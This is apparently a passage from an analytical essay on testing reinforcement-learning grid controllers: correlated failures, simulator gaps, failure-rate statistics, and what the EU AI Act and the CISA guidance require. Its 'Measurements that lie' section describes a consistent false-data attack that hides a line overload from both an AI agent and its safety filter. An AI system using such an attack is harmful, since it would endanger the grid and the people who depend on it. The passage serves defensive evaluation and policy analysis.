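Identical controllers can cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. Germany's rooftop solar systems once followed a simple fixed rule to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz, slightly above the normal 50 Hz. As their number grew, a small disturbance on a sunny day could have removed far more power than the 3,000 MW of fast reserve shared across continental Europe. From 2012 the government required owners to change the settings.

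Copies of one learned agent could behave the same way if thousands of batteries received the same price or frequency signal. The threshold would also be harder to find in a neural network than in a settings menu. Marchesini and colleagues propose multi-agent and hierarchical learning to coordinate controllers, which helps agents that train together but not separate products that share a supplier. Van der Sar and colleagues discuss multi-agent designs mainly as a way to handle larger grids. Neither group includes identical reactions in its list of open problems, although a researcher could test for them by placing many copies of one agent in the same simulated network.

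### Measurements that lie

After a storm cuts the first line in the three-line example, the other two carry 135 MW each, and the line with the 120 MW limit is overloaded. An attacker who changes that line's reading to 115 MW hides the overload. Control-room software would probably detect the change, because identical lines should carry equal loads and the two readings no longer add up to the city's demand of 270 MW. A better-informed attacker would change both line readings to 115 MW and the demand reading to 230 MW. The readings are then consistent, and both the agent and any safety filter that uses them will do nothing while the line overheats.

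Training with random sensor noise is poor preparation for falsified readings that agree with one another, since random errors rarely do. The closest proposal from Marchesini and colleagues is robust reinforcement learning, but they mean robustness to changing supply and demand. Van der Sar and colleagues don't include falsified data among the open problems they discuss either. Buildings face the same kind of attack, but their occupants notice when the rooms are cold.

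### How many hours without a failure?

If an agent causes serious failures at random, at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

P(no failure) = e^{−λT}

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

As with the house trials, the failure-free time must be about three times the interval the tester wants to guarantee. The last two columns of the table use the simulation speeds Pan and colleagues measured on their transmission task.

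| Claim: fewer than one failure in | Failure-free time needed | Hours | PowerZooJax | Conventional set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 years | 260,000 | 10 seconds | 21 minutes |
| 100 years | 300 years | 2.6 million | 1.6 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 1,000 years | 3,000 years | 26 million | 16 minutes | 35 hours |

Computing time is clearly not the obstacle. One problem is that today's agents can't pass, since the best ones in RL2Grid kept the larger grids running for only about a week on average. A deeper problem would remain even for a perfect score. The true failure rate is a sum,

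λ = λ_sim + λ_missing

where λ_sim covers failures that the simulator can represent and λ_missing covers the rest. Simulated hours put a limit on λ_sim only. Suppose an agent causes an overload cascade once in 1,000 years and a voltage collapse once in 20 years, and the simulator doesn't calculate voltages. The agent has a 74% chance of completing 300 simulated years without a failure. Its tester would then claim fewer than one failure per century, when the true figure is about one every 20 years.

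The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved a cascade of rising voltages in which generators disconnected within seconds, according to the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. PowerZooJax's transmission task does not model voltages, and Grid2Op calculates a steady state only every five minutes. Running a controller safely in either simulator, for any number of hours, would therefore not be evidence that a similar blackout wouldn't happen under its control.

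The simulated hours also have to differ from one another. MARL2Grid-TR tests its agents on two years of data, so 300 simulated years would replay the same weather and demand 150 times. A once-in-50-years storm that isn't in those two years would never appear in the test. The result also applies only to the agent that was tested, so a retrained agent would have to be tested again from the start.

Operating hours on a real grid would include the failures missing from simulation, but one grid would need 300 years to collect enough of them. Three hundred comparable grids could do it in a year, if that many existed and their companies agreed to share the risk.

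### What the law and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

The Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An agent that relieves overloaded lines would probably qualify, but a tool that only picks the cheapest control energy might not. The description fits a grid-wide dispatch agent badly, because a grid might come to need the agent to function, and the agent's failure could do more damage than the failure of a separate protective device.

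The table compares the main duties with the evidence that a simulator could provide.

| What the Act requires | What a benchmark result could contribute |
|---|---|
| Tests against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance | Repeatable tests and measures, but not the acceptable failure rate |
| Data that suit the place and purpose of use | Very little from an artificial grid |
| Robustness to errors, faults and attacks | Results with injected faults, and with attacks if someone adds them |
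| Human oversight, including the power to override or stop the system | Nothing, unless human operators take part in the test |
| Records of events during operation | Nothing about the live system |

A survival score on a public grid model would therefore be a small part of the evidence for letting a controller run a live grid. It could justify choosing one learning method over another, or reveal a weakness early. The evidence would be stronger if a grid company ran the same tests on its own confidential model, included the losses and attacks that worry its engineers, and let a regulator inspect the results.

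In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise but do not require owners to decide whether a task needs AI at all, test the AI away from live equipment, keep people accountable for safety and make sure the equipment can keep operating safely when the AI fails.

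A company could use a simulator to test what happens when its agent fails, by switching the agent off during a simulated storm and checking whether the conventional controls recover. The guidance also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose their skills. To test for that, the company would have to have its own operators run the simulated grid without the agent.
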